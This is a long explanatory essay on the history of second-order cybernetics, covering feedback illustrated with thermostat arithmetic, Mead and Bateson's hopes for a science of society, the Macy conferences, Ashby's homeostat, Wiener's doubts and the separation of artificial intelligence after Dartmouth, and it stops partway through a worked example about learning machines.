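# Second-order cybernetics and humane information technology: its social aims, and why few engineering methods followed

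## What first-order and second-order cybernetics are, and the claim to be tested

Cybernetics is the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, in machines, living things and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name from the Greek word for steersman and used it in the title of a 1948 book. Second-order cybernetics, a later form of the field, counts the observer as part of the system. It took shape between about 1968 and the mid-1970s, and Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois, did most to organise it. Adaptive systems change their own behaviour or structure in response to what happens to them. Several people in and around the movement, including the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, wanted such systems to serve human and social well-being.

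First-order cybernetics is the engineering-minded kind, which describes a system from outside. Böhlen and Sujarwo (2020), who were researching plant knowledge in Bali, write in *Return to Bali* that it led to artificial intelligence and robotics, and they call its success "legend". Second-order cybernetics aimed to use control technology to improve the lives of large numbers of people, but they write that it failed to produce "similarly effective procedures" for its ideals. They think this gap remains, and they trace part of machine learning's current problems with unfairness and bias to the split between first-order and second-order cybernetics.

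Marc Böhlen teaches art at the University at Buffalo and calls himself an artist-engineer. Santos (2025), in *Blending art, AI leads to innovative approach to creative practice*, traces his career from a stonemason's firm in Zurich through art history, electrical engineering and robotics, including several years working on fibre optics at IBM. Wawan Sujarwo is an ethnobotanist who studies how people know and use plants, and he worked at the Indonesian Institute of Sciences when the paper came out. In *Kekinian Etnobotani Indonesia*, his 2023 inaugural lecture as a research professor at Indonesia's national research agency, he lists machine learning among the tools his field should take up.

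Neither man is a historian of cybernetics. They build systems, and they gave their verdict in passing while introducing their own project. As they explain in *Machine Learning in Ethnobotany* (2020), that project was partly a trial of collecting field data with mobile phones, and they admit that their system falls short of what they intended. Their paper does not survey what second-order cyberneticians built, and its only source for the movement's agenda is Glanville's *Second Order Cybernetics* (2002), an encyclopedia chapter by a cybernetician who came to the field from architecture. They also make an important concession, that the line between the two kinds of cybernetics is "far less crisp than the ordinal numbering suggests".

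### A thermostat at 20 degrees

Feedback is the return of an action's results to the system, which uses them to choose its next action. The standard example is a thermostat, which Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) break into parts in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*. The goal is the set temperature, say 20 degrees. Perception is a sensor reading, decision is checking whether that reading is below 20, and action is either heating or doing nothing. Cold weather, draughts and open windows are the disturbances. When the room cools below 20 degrees, the heater comes on and warms the air until the sensor reads 20, and then it stops.

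This loop works the same way whatever cooled the room. An outdoor sensor could start the heater before the cold gets in, which Heylighen and Joslyn call feedforward, but the heater would then also run when the oven was already keeping the room warm. Feedback acts only after an error has appeared, but because it keeps acting, errors don't accumulate.

To see when the loop settles, suppose that the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees is multiplied by some number k at each step. (This is a simplification, since a real thermostat only switches on and off.) With k at −0.5, a room 2 degrees too cold becomes 1 degree too warm, then half a degree too cold, and so on towards 20. This is negative feedback, which shrinks a deviation. With k at 1.5, which is roughly what happens if an electrician wires the switch backwards, 2 degrees too cold becomes 3, then 4.5. This is positive feedback,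 which increases a deviation. Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish the two cases by the sign of k alone, which is slightly too simple, because the size of the correction matters as well as its direction. With k at −2, the room swings from 2 degrees too cold to 4 too warm to 8 too cold.

Glanville argues that causation between a thermostat and its heater runs both ways, since the switch turns the heater on and off and the heater's warmth turns the switch on and off. Cyberneticians call this circular causality. The loop has no first cause, and the steady temperature is a property of the whole arrangement. On his account, people call the switch the controller because it uses less energy than the heater, but an observer assigns the roles of controller and controlled.

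In this literature, an observer is whoever draws a system's boundary, names its goal and measures it. The observer can be a scientist, a designer, a user or even a machine. An engineer who asks whether the thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees is asking a first-order question, and can answer it with a thermometer.

The second-order questions concern the people. Who chose 20? Perhaps it was a landlord who pays for the gas, or a manufacturer who shipped the device with that setting; the thermostat has only the goal that somebody built into it. Who counts as part of the household? A sensor in the hall leaves out the grandmother in the back bedroom. How does measuring change what people do? If a display in the kitchen shows each day's heating cost, some families will put on jumpers, a child will breathe on the sensor to see what happens, and next month's readings will describe a household that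 the display has changed.

None of this makes the engineer's answer wrong. Glanville compares the two kinds of cybernetics to Newton's and Einstein's physics, and treats the first-order kind as the special case in which the link back from the observed to the observer is weak enough to ignore. For a boiler in an empty warehouse it surely is. But the comparison makes second-order cybernetics look more exact than it is. Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's at low speeds, and a physicist can calculate the error in Newton's equations at any given speed. Glanville describes the weakening of the link in words, so an engineer cannot measure whether it is weak enough to ignore.

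### Three meanings of "second-order"

People use the term for at least three things, and a method that served one of them could be useless for the others.

Second-order cybernetics most often means that the observer belongs inside the system. In *Ethics and Second order Cybernetics*, von Foerster contrasts a person who feels like an independent observer, watching the world go by, with one who feels like an actor in the give and take of human relations. Glanville makes the same point with a physics experiment. The student slides the lens, screen and lamp until a sharp image appears, stops, and writes up the experiment as if everything had simply happened.

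Second-order cybernetics can also mean cybernetics applied to cybernetics. Mead suggested to the newly founded American Society for Cybernetics that if a science of feedback works, its practitioners should use it to run their own affairs. Von Foerster (1979) took the title *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* from this idea, and later explained that a cybernetician who enters the domain of cybernetics has to account for his or her own activity. Management consultants face a similar problem when their own firm is badly run.

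Von Foerster's best-known formula, which Scott (2004) dates to 1974 in *Second-order Cybernetics*, defines first-order cybernetics as the study of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the study of observing systems. Here the difference lies in the subject matter. A thermostat is an observed system, while a family, a brain or a scientific society is an observing one because it draws its own distinctions, including distinctions about whoever studies it. An engineer can take a thermostat apart and reassemble it, but the second-order cyberneticist, according to Heylighen and Joslyn, deals with an agent that interacts with another agent, the observer. A description of the course that von Foerster and his students put together at BCL in 1973–74 places homeostasis (the way a body keeps its inner conditions steady), habituation and adaptation on the first-order side, and cognition, dialogue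 and social life on the second-order side.

Work can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting all of them. A zoologist who studies how bats find moths is studying observing systems, but may do so entirely from outside. An ecologist who stirs up mud when she wades into a stream to take a sample is part of what she measures, though the stream is not an observing system. A learned society that reforms its elections according to its own theory has applied cybernetics to cybernetics without using a machine.

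None of the three definitions is a plan for improving society, either. Böhlen and Sujarwo describe second-order cybernetics by its aims, which are attention to the social side of information technology and the use of adaptive systems in organisations and politics. An argument about responsibility connects the definitions to these aims. Glanville counts ethics among the movement's central concepts, arguing that observers cannot be separated from their observations and so must answer for them. That is reasonable, but a person could accept it and still have no idea what to build, or could accept responsibility for designing missiles and go on designing them.

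### Whether there was a break at all

Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, and Cliff Joslyn, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that cybernetics ever split into two kinds. They argue that most of the founders already held the supposedly new views, naming the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Bateson. All three agreed, openly or by implication, that living systems are autonomous and organise themselves and that a model depends on whoever makes it. The leaders of the 1970s, among them von Foerster, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, had taken part in "first-order" cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s. Heylighen and Joslyn see a steady shift towards autonomy and the role of the observer, with no clean break. On their account, the "second-order" label came after control engineering and computer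 science had become separate disciplines, when the remaining cyberneticians wanted to distinguish themselves from the engineers.

The objection looks right as history, although the two who raise it may be impatient with the second-order movement, which they think went too far. The movement's supporters concede most of the point. Scott, who worked with Pask and knew many of the others, writes that the distinction was present in the early cyberneticians' thinking from the outset, before the field had a name. Glanville does call what happened between 1968 and 1976 a revolution, but he ends by suggesting that everyone drop the labels "first-order" and "second-order" and talk only of cybernetics.

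It also undermines the classification behind the 2020 claim. If Ashby's and McCulloch's work is counted as first-order, along with everything the engineers made of it, then "second-order cybernetics" names only the people who remained after the engineers left. Such a group will have few engineering procedures more or less automatically, whatever the merits of its ideas. Heylighen and Joslyn similarly say that cybernetics as a whole lost enthusiasm, funding and practitioners to its specialised offshoots, including computer science and artificial intelligence.

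They also offer a less comfortable explanation, that the stress on subjectivity led many second-order authors to abandon mathematical modelling and confine themselves to philosophical or literary discussion. One second-order idea is that a model can change the thing it describes. They find it ironic that the computer simulation of this idea they single out as elegant came from an economist, Brian Arthur. That someone outside the movement could program the idea is evidence against the view that such ideas were too vague for a computer, and it fits the view that the movement's members had stopped trying. But it is only one example, and a simulation is still some way from a method for improving a school or a heating system.

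### What counts as a procedure

Böhlen and Sujarwo do not define "procedure." A workable definition requires stated inputs, steps that another team can follow, and a check of success. The thermostat meets this definition because its inputs are a set temperature and a reading, its step is to compare them, and anyone with a second thermometer can check the result. "Remember that the observer is part of the system" may be good advice, but it has none of these parts.

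Harder cases lie in between. Suppose a household wants a procedure for choosing the temperature. It could ask everyone who lives there what they would like, set the dial to the average, and ask again in a month. Another family could follow the same procedure once it had decided whether a lodger gets a vote. But the people are now part of the system and can work out how it treats their answers. If three of them want 18, 20 and 22, the average is 20. If the third says 25, the average is 21, and next month everybody exaggerates. Setting the dial to the middle answer removes the incentive, because the middle of 18, 20 and 25 is still 20. So a second-order difficulty can have an ordinary procedural remedy. It is harder to check whether the procedure has worked. If the family reports that it is happier, the cause may be the temperature or may be that people like being asked, and nobody can tell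 which from the family's reports alone.

The same three conditions apply to a teaching machine, a national control room, a school of therapy or a system that learns from its users. Since there was no clean break between first-order and second-order cybernetics, a method's date and its inventor's label are weak evidence of which one it belongs to. The evidence must show that the makers treated the observer as part of the system, and that the method served the kind of human purpose the movement cared about.

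The 2020 claim is, in effect, that second-order methods never matched first-order ones. This is a strong negative claim, covering half a century, several countries and fields as different as schooling and economic planning, and one good counterexample would weaken it. Glanville, the source that Böhlen and Sujarwo cite, devotes a long section to practice and offers many candidates: a machine that Pask built in the early 1950s to train keyboard operators, work on management by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, a system for steering Chile's economy that he admits nobody fully tested, and a good deal of work in design. Some of his examples are generous. He says that the internet realises second-order principles, while granting that it began as a first-order device, but resembling those principles does not show that it was derived from them.

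The word "similarly" makes Böhlen and Sujarwo's claim easier to defend, because the comparison is with artificial intelligence and robotics, which a keyboard trainer was never going to match. But how well a method works and how far it spreads are separate matters. If a method worked for people who had never met its inventor, second-order cybernetics would still be far behind robotics, though it would have produced some procedures. The question would then be why there were so few and why they stayed small.

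## 1941 to 1953: Mead, Bateson and the hope for a science of society

In a 1942 paper on the deliberate cultivation of democratic values, Margaret Mead doubted that anyone could use the methods of science to improve a society and still leave its people free. Gregory Bateson, then her husband, wrote a reply called "Social Planning and the Concept of Deutero-Learning". He reprinted it in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), along with the passage of Mead's that had prompted it.

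Mead advised social scientists who wanted to change their own culture to count themselves as part of the experimental material. She wrote that working towards a defined end would commit them to manipulating people, and so to negating democracy, and proposed that they set a direction but leave the destination open. Her advice to count themselves as part of the material was already the second-order idea that the observer belongs inside the system, several years before Wiener named cybernetics.

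Mead and Bateson had practical reasons to care, because both did war work on morale. The Library of Congress exhibition *Margaret Mead* includes cards from *Democracies and Dictators*, a board game the couple developed and marketed, in which democracies and dictators play by different rules. Mead wrote that "for propaganda purposes" the whole family should ideally play it, which made the game a small example of what she was warning about.

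### What the means teach

Bateson argues that people, unlike tools, learn from what a planner does with them, and they learn more than the planner meant to teach. A hammer does not change when somebody uses its handle as a lever. He imagines a planner who trains children to spy on their parents in order to root out an attitude that obstructs the plan. The children learn to spy, but they also learn what authority is like, and this affects all their later dealings with it. The planner may therefore gain an early advantage and then lose the society he wanted. A planner who wants a democratic society has to consider what people learn from the methods, whatever their stated aim.

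Bateson acknowledged a gap in this argument in a parenthetical remark. He wrote that the Nazi plan would probably not break down for this reason, because its makers wanted the unpleasant habits that its methods taught. His argument against manipulation therefore applies only to planners who want people to end up free, though those were the planners Mead was addressing.

To make a science of this, Bateson needed a way to measure the by-product, and he looked for one in the psychology laboratory, where people get better at learning experiments as they do more of them. Suppose a student reads each of three lists of nonsense syllables ten times, and recalls 40 per cent of the first, 50 per cent of the second and 57 per cent of the third. Bateson called the learning within a list proto-learning and the improvement from list to list deutero-learning. If an experimenter plots the scores against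 the number of the list, the slope of the line is the rate of deutero-learning, a definition that other laboratories could use independently.

Bateson then went much further, proposing that learning to learn is the same thing as acquiring a habit of seeing events as one kind of sequence rather than another. He took four standard laboratory situations and asked what outlook went with each. In Pavlov's experiment the buzzer comes before the meat powder whatever the dog does, and a creature that knew only this would be a fatalist who looks for omens. An animal that gets food by lifting a leg learns that acts have rewards, while one that prevents a shock by lifting a leg learns to avert danger by acting in time. In rote learning, each thing the subject says is the cue for the next. Bateson thought that the Trobriand Islanders lived largely by Pavlov's pattern, that the Balinese, whom he and Mead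 had studied, combined rote with avoidance, and that Westerners mixed reward with avoidance.

The essay has several names for what people acquire in this way, and the journal article *Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* lists "acquisition of insight" and "apperceptive habits" among them. The trouble goes beyond names. Getting faster at syllable lists and coming to regard oneself as free are different things, and Bateson's graph measures only the speed. He admitted that experiments on deutero-learning would be almost impossible once they went beyond rote tasks, and he proposed comparing whole cultures instead. (He later expanded the idea into a scheme of numbered levels of learning.)

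Bateson ends the essay with a strange suggestion. If a vague fear keeps the Balinese busy and happy, he says, a vague hope of enormous achievement might do the same for Americans. Nobody would need to define the achievement or be able to test whether it was just around the corner. Earlier he asks how to rig a maze so that a rat gets a "repeated and reinforced impression of his own free will". Someone who rigs mazes for that purpose, or raises children on a hope that nobody can test, is surely manipulating them, however kindly. As a procedure, the essay specifies an input, the way adults treat children, and sketches the steps. It includes no way to check success, and the hope it recommends works only if people cannot test it.

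### What they wanted from the Macy conferences

Mead and Bateson still lacked an account of goals that did not begin with a planner. They heard one in 1942, at a Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation meeting in New York on "cerebral inhibition". Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, spoke there about his work with Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on mechanisms that steer by their own errors. In *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, Bateson and Mead, 1976), Mead and Bateson discuss the meeting with the magazine editor Stewart Brand. Bateson remembers that people mostly discussed feedback over lunch, and Mead tells him that she heard about it in the sessions, but they agree that it was exciting. Bateson calls feedback "a solution to the problem of purpose", since a missile that corrects its course by the angle between its heading and its target pursues a goal without any mystery.

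Bateson already had a social use for the idea. In New Guinea he had described interactions in which each party's behavior provokes more of the same from the other, a process he named schismogenesis. The Quaker mathematician L. F. Richardson had written equations for one such process, the arms race. In them, each country adds arms in proportion to the other's strength, and an improved version includes a "fatigue" term for the drain on its own resources. Suppose two countries have 10 units of arms each, and every year each adds half of the other's strength and scraps three-tenths of its own. Both go to 12, then 14.4, and keep growing. If they add three-tenths and scrap half, both go to 8, then 6.4, and keep shrinking toward zero.

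Scholars knew about vicious circles well before the war. According to Bateson, they lacked an explanation for why most of these circles do not run out of control, and negative feedback gave them one. His example is a factory where the gulf between bosses and workers has grown too wide. If they all play cricket, he says, they become rivals on equal terms, and it doesn't matter who wins. This is nearly a procedure, but Bateson doesn't report how many factories it worked in.

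Bateson spent much of the war overseas. Within days of his return in 1945 he asked Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised the foundation's meetings, for a conference on "that stuff", and learned that Fremont-Smith had just arranged one with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch as chairman. The group met ten times between March 1946 and April 1953, nine times in New York and finally in Princeton. According to Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the meetings brought together about twenty people from different fields for two days of informal papers, arguments and meals. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences lists 21 members at the start, including the mathematicians Wiener, John von Neumann and Walter Pitts, along with Bigelow, several physiologists and psychiatrists, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Mead and Bateson represented anthropology. No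 economist attended, according to the society, though Wiener names Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote a book on the theory of games with von Neumann, as the group's adviser on economics.

Mead and Bateson hoped above all for a common language. In 1967, Mead recalled wanting one abstract enough to cross the disciplines and sophisticated enough "to solve complex human problems" (quoted on the society's page *A quote from Margaret Mead's 1967 'Cybernetics of Cybernetics'*). At the first conference, Bateson began by arguing that the social sciences needed sound theory. He explained the difference between learning and learning to learn, and asked the computer experts whether a machine could do either. In September 1946 he organised an extra meeting, on "Teleological Mechanisms in Society", so that social scientists could hear Wiener and von Neumann. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton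 attended, but neither ever came to a main conference.

For Mead the biggest gain, outside the study of social organisation, was a new view of mothers and infants. She told Brand that her colleagues had put too much weight on temperament, as though a hyperactive baby got one sort of mothering and a quiet baby another. In that account, influence runs only from baby to mother. But suppose a baby cries, his mother picks him up, and he learns that crying brings her. The next time, she is responding to a baby whom her own last response has changed. A researcher who scores the two separately will miss the system they form, in which each affects the other. This changes what researchers should observe, but it does not tell a mother how to respond to her baby, and Mead did not say that it did.

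Mead thought Lewin had misunderstood feedback. By her account, he came to think it meant going back to a group and telling its members what had happened, and he died in early 1947, before anyone could correct him. His version then spread through international conferences and training groups. But if the members use the report to decide how to behave at the next meeting, it is feedback in the ordinary sense, with people in the loop. It is also closer to a usable procedure than anything Mead or Bateson took from the Macy conferences, because another team can observe a meeting, report on it to those who were there, and see whether the next one goes differently.

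The conferences as a whole gave social questions little time. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions by topic, and the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces his count. Of about 54 discussions, 17 dealt with logical machines as models of the brain and the computer. Eleven dealt with human and social communication, but six of those were about language and one was about the theory of games, leaving four on other aspects of the subject.

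### The homeostat

In March 1952, at the ninth conference, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented the period's clearest model of an adaptive system. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) tries to reconcile the fact that the nervous system adapts with the hypothesis that it is a mechanism. His evidence was the homeostat, an electrical machine he built at Barnwood House, the Gloucester hospital where he directed research. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* dates it to 1947, while Venturelli (2016), who examines its workings in detail, says Ashby finished it in 1948.

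Ashby's homeostat had four identical units, each containing a magnet that could swing in an electric field. The magnet's central position counted as stable. Ashby connected every unit to the others, so when one magnet swung, it changed the current feeding the other three and they swung too. Their movement then changed the current feeding the first.

An organism must keep some variables, such as body temperature, within limits to stay alive. Ashby called these essential variables, and the positions of the magnets represented them in his homeostat. As long as the magnets stayed within their limits, the wiring stayed the same. When a magnet moved outside its limits, a rotary switch in its unit jumped to another of 25 settings, each of which fed the magnet differently. The settings came in random order, and the switch kept jumping until the magnet returned within its limits.

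As in the thermostat example, each step multiplies the error by some number k. An electrician has to correct a thermostat with a bad k, but the homeostat draws a new k for itself. Suppose the error starts at 1, the limit is 10 on either side of the centre, and the switch can move only after every fourth step. If k is −2, the error goes to −2, 4, −8 and 16, which is outside the limit, so the switch jumps. If the new k is 1.5, the error reaches 81 after four more steps, and the switch jumps again. If k is now −0.5, the error shrinks to about 5 after another four steps, and the switch stays where it is. Ashby called a system that recovers its stability this way ultrastable.

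The audience was sceptical. Venturelli, relying on the histories by Dupuy and John Johnston, reports that Bigelow, Pitts and Henry Quastler asked sarcastically whether Ashby would go so far as to claim that random search was the best way for an organism to find new solutions. Bigelow also complained that Ashby had not made clear which living system the machine represented. He and Pitts pressed Ashby to explain in what sense the machine learned at all.

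The critics had a strong case on learning. The homeostat's four switches have 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combined settings. If half the settings suit each part of a machine, and all the parts have to come right at once, a machine with four parts needs 16 tries on average and one with twenty parts needs about a million. Natural selection also depends on blind variation, but unlike the homeostat it keeps partial successes. The homeostat also stores nothing from its earlier searches. If an experimenter moves it back and forth between two environments that need different wiring, it has to search afresh each time, so its line on Bateson's graph would be flat. This makes it a weak theory of the brain, but Ashby had also set out to show that a plain mechanism could produce adaptive behaviour on its own, and the objections do not refute that.

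The homeostat clearly qualifies as a procedure, since Ashby specified the parts and the steps and anyone can see whether the magnets return to the centre. Asaro adds that its goal-directed search later became central to artificial intelligence. But Ashby chose the essential variables and their limits himself. In a society, people would have to agree on which variables were essential, and each random rewiring might take up a year of their lives.

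### Wiener's refusal

By then Wiener had stopped coming to the conferences. He had already written in *Cybernetics* that Mead and Bateson had urged him to devote much of his energy to the social side of the subject because society's problems were so pressing. He sympathised but declined, because he did not believe that enough progress was possible to have an "appreciable therapeutic effect".

Wiener's first objection was that runs of social statistics are too short. Estimating how a process behaves requires a long record under roughly constant conditions, and social conditions change too quickly to provide one. He saw no use in combining figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, or for rubber from before and after the motor car. Suppose an economy's yearly growth varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently from year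 to year. The average of n years then has a typical error of 4/√n, so reducing the error to one point takes 16 years of data, and reducing it to a quarter of a point takes 256. Major inventions will have changed the economy long before then.

The premise holds for forecasts of a whole society but is much weaker for smaller questions. Wiener himself allows that figures for venereal disease from before and after the drug salvarsan are worth comparing to judge the drug. A researcher can also replace one long run of data with many short ones, for example by watching a thousand mothers and infants for an afternoon each. More surprisingly, the premise does not fit Wiener's own subject. He had spent the war predicting the paths of aircraft, which requires statistics of the past, but a thermostat needs no forecast, and Ashby's machine could find a workable correction without any statistics, as long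 as the failures along the way were tolerable.

Mead answered that the mathematicians wanted quantity and refused to look at pattern. She told Brand that all anyone could get out of people like Wiener was "You need a longer run." She had a decent example from Bali of what pattern could do. The Balinese told her and Bateson that men there married by capturing their brides, which didn't fit anything else the couple knew about Bali. When their cook set out to capture a girl, Bateson went along early in the morning and found her waiting. If another group had been watching, she would have screamed and let the cook carry her off, because that was good manners. Knowing the pattern had led the couple to doubt what they were told, and one morning's observation confirmed the doubt, though this is only a single anecdote. Later in the same conversation, Mead defended the films the couple made in Bali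 against Bateson, who had come to prefer short shots chosen by the cameraman. She argued that each film gave "a long enough run" for other people to see what was happening.

Wiener's second premise is that observers disturb what they observe. He thought the exact sciences owed their success to the observer's isolation from the thing observed. Astronomers are too small to affect the stars, and physicists deal with atoms in such numbers that only the average matters. A social scientist lives on the same scale as the people under study. Wiener doubted that any community was quite the same after an anthropologist's visit, and he wrote that "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market."

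For example, suppose the price of wheat is normally 100 but is heading for 80 because farmers plan to sow too much. If a forecaster they trust publishes a forecast of 80, some of them will sow less. Suppose their response raises the final price by one point for every two points by which the forecast falls short of 100. The price then comes out at 90, so publishing the forecast has made it wrong by 10. If she publishes 90, the price comes out at 85. But if she publishes 86⅔, the farmers' response raises the price from 80 to exactly 86⅔.

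An observer who disturbs the market can still be right about it if she knows the size of her own effect. In this example the size is one half, but she can learn it only from what happened after earlier forecasts, of which there may have been six, so the second premise depends on the first. The farmers are learning too. Once they realise that she allows for their reaction, they may react differently, which is an example of what Bateson called deutero-learning. Wiener was right that this limits precision, and he put the limit at "a very few decimal places". That limit does not rule out a therapeutic effect, because a heating system works with very little precision.

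Wiener's other doubt concerned power, and better data would not have removed it. He argued that the people who control newspapers and radio are those most caught up in the pursuit of money and influence, so the system that ought to keep a society stable is in the wrong hands. He compared his hopeful friends to mice planning to bell the cat. The economists Hanappi and Hanappi-Egger (2001) returned to the chapter half a century later and think that his argument about information and power still matters. Other writers were less cautious from the start about applying these ideas to society. Tustin (1952), in *Feedback*, an article in *Scientific American*, extended the principle to "the tides of human affairs". Geyer and van der Zouwen (1994), in *Norbert Wiener and the Social Sciences*, describe sociologists and political scientists whom Wiener inspired despite his reservations.

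Second-order cybernetics later took the second premise as its subject. Mead had advised in 1942 that social scientists should count themselves as part of the experiment. Wiener accepted in *Cybernetics* that they were part of it, but saw this as a reason to expect little from them. The two positions are compatible, since a person can be inside a system and also measure it badly, and neither Mead nor Wiener asked how observers might estimate their own effect. The founders had the idea before 1950, as Heylighen and Joslyn maintain, but they treated it mainly as a warning.

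The Macy conferences hardly pursued the question of the observer. The American Society for Cybernetics finds one explicit discussion of it in all ten, in March 1949. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie raised the difficulty of the therapist's presence in psychoanalysis, and Wiener replied that measurement interferes with what scientists measure. That meeting was Heinz von Foerster's first, and the group made him editor of its proceedings. The psychoanalysts and Gestalt psychologists kept bringing up subjective experience, and the mathematicians and physiologists kept criticising them for vagueness. In 1967 Mead said of the plan for joint research in a common language that "the whole thing fragmented."

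McCulloch, who had to sum up the ten conferences, was harsher. He wrote that the members, himself included, stood convicted of "gross ignorance and worse, of theoretical incompetence". Many of them had tried observations and experiments between sessions, but they generally found six months too short to collect enough data.

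## 1955 to 1974: artificial intelligence takes its own name, machines and money

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, two years after the last Macy conference, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. Their colleagues were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. The four started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it.

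The conjecture implies that a researcher should first describe an ability, then turn the description into a program and run it. The linguist Emily Bender objects, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that by calling it a conjecture the four avoided having to support it or define its terms. They did offer no evidence for it, but a guess is a fair place to start research if its failures will show, and here they would show when a program could not do the job.

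The four had in mind well-defined problems, meaning those for which someone can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Finding a proof in logic is such a problem. Mead's problem of how to improve a society and leave its people free is not, and neither is a family's problem of how warm to keep the house. The seven topics in the proposal run from language and "neuron nets" to randomness in creative thinking, and none of them concerns society. The new field therefore had a check of success from the beginning, which Bateson's essay on planning lacked, partly because it left out the questions that Mead and Bateson cared about most.

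The Rockefeller Foundation was doubtful. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one of the foundation's directors, Robert Morison, pushed McCarthy and Shannon to widen the range of participants before it granted $7,500. Most of the money was for the academics' summer salaries, while IBM and Bell paid their own employees.

### Why McCarthy avoided the word "cybernetics"

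About three decades later, McCarthy explained the name in a hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays by philosophers and social scientists. He wrote that he had invented it partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cyberneticians were wrong to concentrate on analog feedback. (An analog machine represents a number by a physical quantity such as a current, while a digital one stores it as symbols.) He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

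This is one man's memory, from a piece defending his field against outsiders. But the proposal is consistent with it, since its list of topics mentions neither feedback nor Wiener. Bender thinks the name was a marketing term that tied together unrelated problems, appealed to a funder and kept Wiener at a distance. The historian Thomas Haigh similarly describes the name as a brand in *Conjoined Twins*, a 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM*.

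A technical disagreement also lay behind the name. McCarthy says the Dartmouth meeting was the first to publicly emphasize pursuing artificial intelligence by programming computers rather than building machines, and that Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby did not think in those terms. Alan Turing had made the point in 1950, but when McCarthy later asked a panel of pioneers whether any of them had read Turing's paper early on, none had. McCarthy and Minsky had not always worked that way either. Minsky had built a machine to simulate learning by nerve nets, and he told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him but Wiener had not.

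The most persuasive demonstration of programming was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with the programmer J. C. Shaw at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research institute. The program proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. It treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to eliminate unpromising branches.

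### The same people in the same rooms

Stuart Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), he writes that people who wanted to study the brain and people who wanted to write programs separated at Dartmouth and interacted little afterwards. Glanville (2008), in *A Cybernetic Musing*, follows him more cautiously, saying that engineers and epistemologists began to separate at Dartmouth.

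Attendance at later meetings is evidence against the stronger version. Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* lists Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Shaw among those at the first conference on self-organizing systems in 1959, along with von Foerster, McCulloch, Pask and the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt. They shared the problem of explaining how order can grow when, by the second law of thermodynamics, disorder tends to increase. Von Foerster's answer was that an organism takes energy and order from its surroundings, so order can grow in one place while disorder grows overall.

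Von Foerster's laboratory, the BCL, held another such conference at Allerton Park in Illinois, which Asaro dates to June 1960 and Umpleby to 1961. The first symposium on bionics took place in September 1960. The Air Force flight surgeon Jack Steele had coined the word for engineering based on living systems. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the Artificial Intelligence Center grew directly out of a physics group's interest in "learning machines" and "self-organizing systems", according to SRI's own history.

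AI and cybernetics took more like a decade than a summer to separate. Asaro dates the break to the end of the 1960s and attributes it to struggles over funding and the ordinary process of forming a discipline. Haigh writes that AI's leaders drew firm boundaries in those years to exclude topics they had inherited from cybernetics. Minsky co-wrote a 1969 book on the limits of a simple kind of neural network that Rosenblatt had championed. In the 1970s, researchers cited work on neural networks much less often than work on symbolic AI. Newell later recalled that the people who worked on continuous systems "ended up in electrical-engineering departments" and the AI people in computer science.

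### Telling a vertical stripe from a horizontal one

Suppose two laboratories want a machine that uses a three-by-three grid of light cells to tell whether the stripe on a card is vertical or horizontal.

The AI researcher begins by describing how the two stripes differ. A vertical stripe covers the middle column and a horizontal stripe covers the middle row, so the program counts the covered cells in that column and that row and compares the totals. For a vertical stripe, the total is 3 for the column and 1 for the row. The researcher shows the machine forty cards, counts its mistakes, and corrects the program if it made any.

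The cybernetician builds a network that connects every cell to a left lamp and a right lamp, with 18 connections in all. Covered cells send current through their connections. The lamp that receives more current lights up, and the connections that helped to light it conduct a little better next time. Murray Babcock, a doctoral student at the BCL, built a far more elaborate machine on this principle. The cybernetician does not define a stripe for the network or assign a meaning to either lamp.

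In a simple example, each connection starts with a strength of 1 and gains 0.1 when it helps to light a lamp. The first card is vertical, and by chance the left lamp lights, so the three connections from the middle column to that lamp rise to 1.1. The next card is horizontal and also covers the centre cell, so the left lamp receives 1 + 1.1 + 1 = 3.1 and the right lamp only 3. The left lamp lights again, and from then on it will light for every card.

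Suppose the parts in a second copy differ slightly, and the outer two cells of the middle row have connections of 1.1 to the right lamp. The horizontal card then sends 3.2 to the right lamp and 3.1 to the left. The right lamp lights, and this machine distinguishes the two kinds of card as long as they keep alternating.

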